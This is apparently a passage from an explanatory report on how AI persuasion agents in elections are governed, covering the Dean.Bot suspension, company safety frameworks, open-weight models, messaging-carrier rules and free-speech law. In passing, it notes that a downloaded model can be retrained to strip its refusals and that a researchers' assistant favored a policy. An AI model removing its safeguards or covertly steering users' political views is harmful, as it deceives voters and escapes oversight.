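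In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot called Dean.Bot for a group supporting the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The bot imitated Phillips. It told people it was an AI, but OpenAI cited its rules against campaigning and against impersonating someone without their consent. The Washington Post had written about the bot shortly before the suspension, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would have noticed a less prominent bot.

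An AI company can see what customers send to its models, so it has a better chance than a regulator of catching misuse. But misuse can be hard to recognize, because a persuasion campaign's text asking a voter about schools looks much like one from a school district. The company's rules also bind only its customers, so they don't stop the company from having its own assistant favor a policy, as the researchers' assistant did in the basic income experiment.

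### Persuasion in safety frameworks

The companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its first framework, in December 2023, and later rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

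In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The versions of Anthropic's framework published up to 2025 focused on weapons and on AI that can do AI research, and set no threshold for persuasion.

OpenAI's choice makes sense if the danger comes from what particular customers do, but less so if a model could become too persuasive for usage rules to contain, which is the possibility Google's threshold addresses. Neither approach would keep a model off the market just because it beats elite debaters.

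### Models that anyone can download

The Washington Post reported that when it first asked about Dean.Bot, the group behind the bot told Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models. OpenAI's suspension ended the project anyway, but the plan shows why usage rules have limited effect. A campaign refused by one company can download another company's model and run it on its own computers. The company that made the model then can't see the conversations or close an account.

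Downloadable models often come with conditions too. Meta's license for Llama, for instance, forbids presenting the model's output as human. To enforce this, Meta would have to discover the violation, identify the violator and take them to court. A person can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its built-in refusals. Using a downloaded model to persuade people doesn't require much money, since a small model trained to persuade did well in the *Science* experiment.

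Laws don't have the same gap. The European Commission confirms that Article 50 applies to open-source systems, although it doesn't apply to someone who only releases a free component such as a model. Whoever turns the model into an agent is responsible for the disclosure.

This works better against Eva's campaign than against an anonymous group in another country. But such a group still needs companies to deliver its messages to voters, and those companies can refuse.

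### Getting the message delivered

US phone companies require organizations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register who they are and what they will send. Political senders also go through Campaign Verify, a nonprofit service that checks their identity against official election filings. Phone companies block bulk texts from unregistered numbers and filter messages that look like spam. Complaints from recipients can also get a sender cut off.

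Calls face similar checks. US phone companies attach a digital signature to calls so that the receiving company can tell whether the caller ID is genuine, and they may label suspicious calls as spam. Since 2025, iPhones have been able to ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings. Sam could answer honestly, but Maria could then decline the call.

WhatsApp is stricter about politics, and its business terms have barred political parties, candidates and campaigns from the platform that companies use to send automated messages. The terms for ordinary accounts forbid bulk and automated messaging. A health service can use the business platform, but only to contact people who have agreed to hear from it. It has to start conversations with a WhatsApp-approved template, and can reply freely for 24 hours after the person's last message.

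These terms matter most in countries such as India and Brazil, where campaigns depend on WhatsApp. Party workers there can still message people they know, but the terms don't allow an agent to contact millions of strangers.

Eva's campaign also can't recruit people through advertisements on the largest platforms, as Chen and colleagues did for their tuition chatbot. Google and Meta both stopped selling political advertising in the EU in October 2025 because they considered the new regulation unworkable. The regulation was meant to make political advertising more transparent, but it ended much of it, including advertisements for agents that would have disclosed everything.

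These checks are better at establishing who the sender is than whether its agent behaves well. A registered campaign can still tell voters false things. But registration leaves a record linking the messages to an organization, and regulators and journalists need that record to hold someone responsible.

### The free-speech objection

Asking people for their votes is central to what free-speech guarantees protect, and critics of these rules argue that a candidate doesn't lose that protection by using a machine. In 1995 the US Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that makes Sam announce its purpose forces Dana's campaign to say something it would rather not, and the British disclosure experiment suggests that this could take away a good part of the campaign's effect. Strict rules may also favor candidates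 who can afford lawyers and human staff over someone like Shamaine Daniels.

In 2025 a federal judge struck down California's law against deceptive AI-generated election content, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The judge accepted that deepfakes can do harm but thought the law restricted far too much speech.

Supporters of disclosure reply that a campaign can still argue whatever it likes. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Citizens United* in 2010. It struck down limits on corporate political spending but, by eight votes to one, upheld the requirement that political advertisements name their sponsor. Consent rules for calls are justified differently, on the grounds that freedom to speak doesn't include a right to make someone's phone ring. In 2020 the Court kept the ban on robocalls to mobiles and removed only an exception for collecting government debts,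 because that exception favored one kind of message over others.

This reply is convincing for rules about who is speaking and whether they may call, but much less so for rules about what an agent may argue. An official who wanted to punish Sam for a misleading account of pension policy would have to decide which account is correct, and might work for a government that Eva wants to vote out. Because Article 5 requires significant harm, its ban is weak against election lies but also harder for such a government to abuse.
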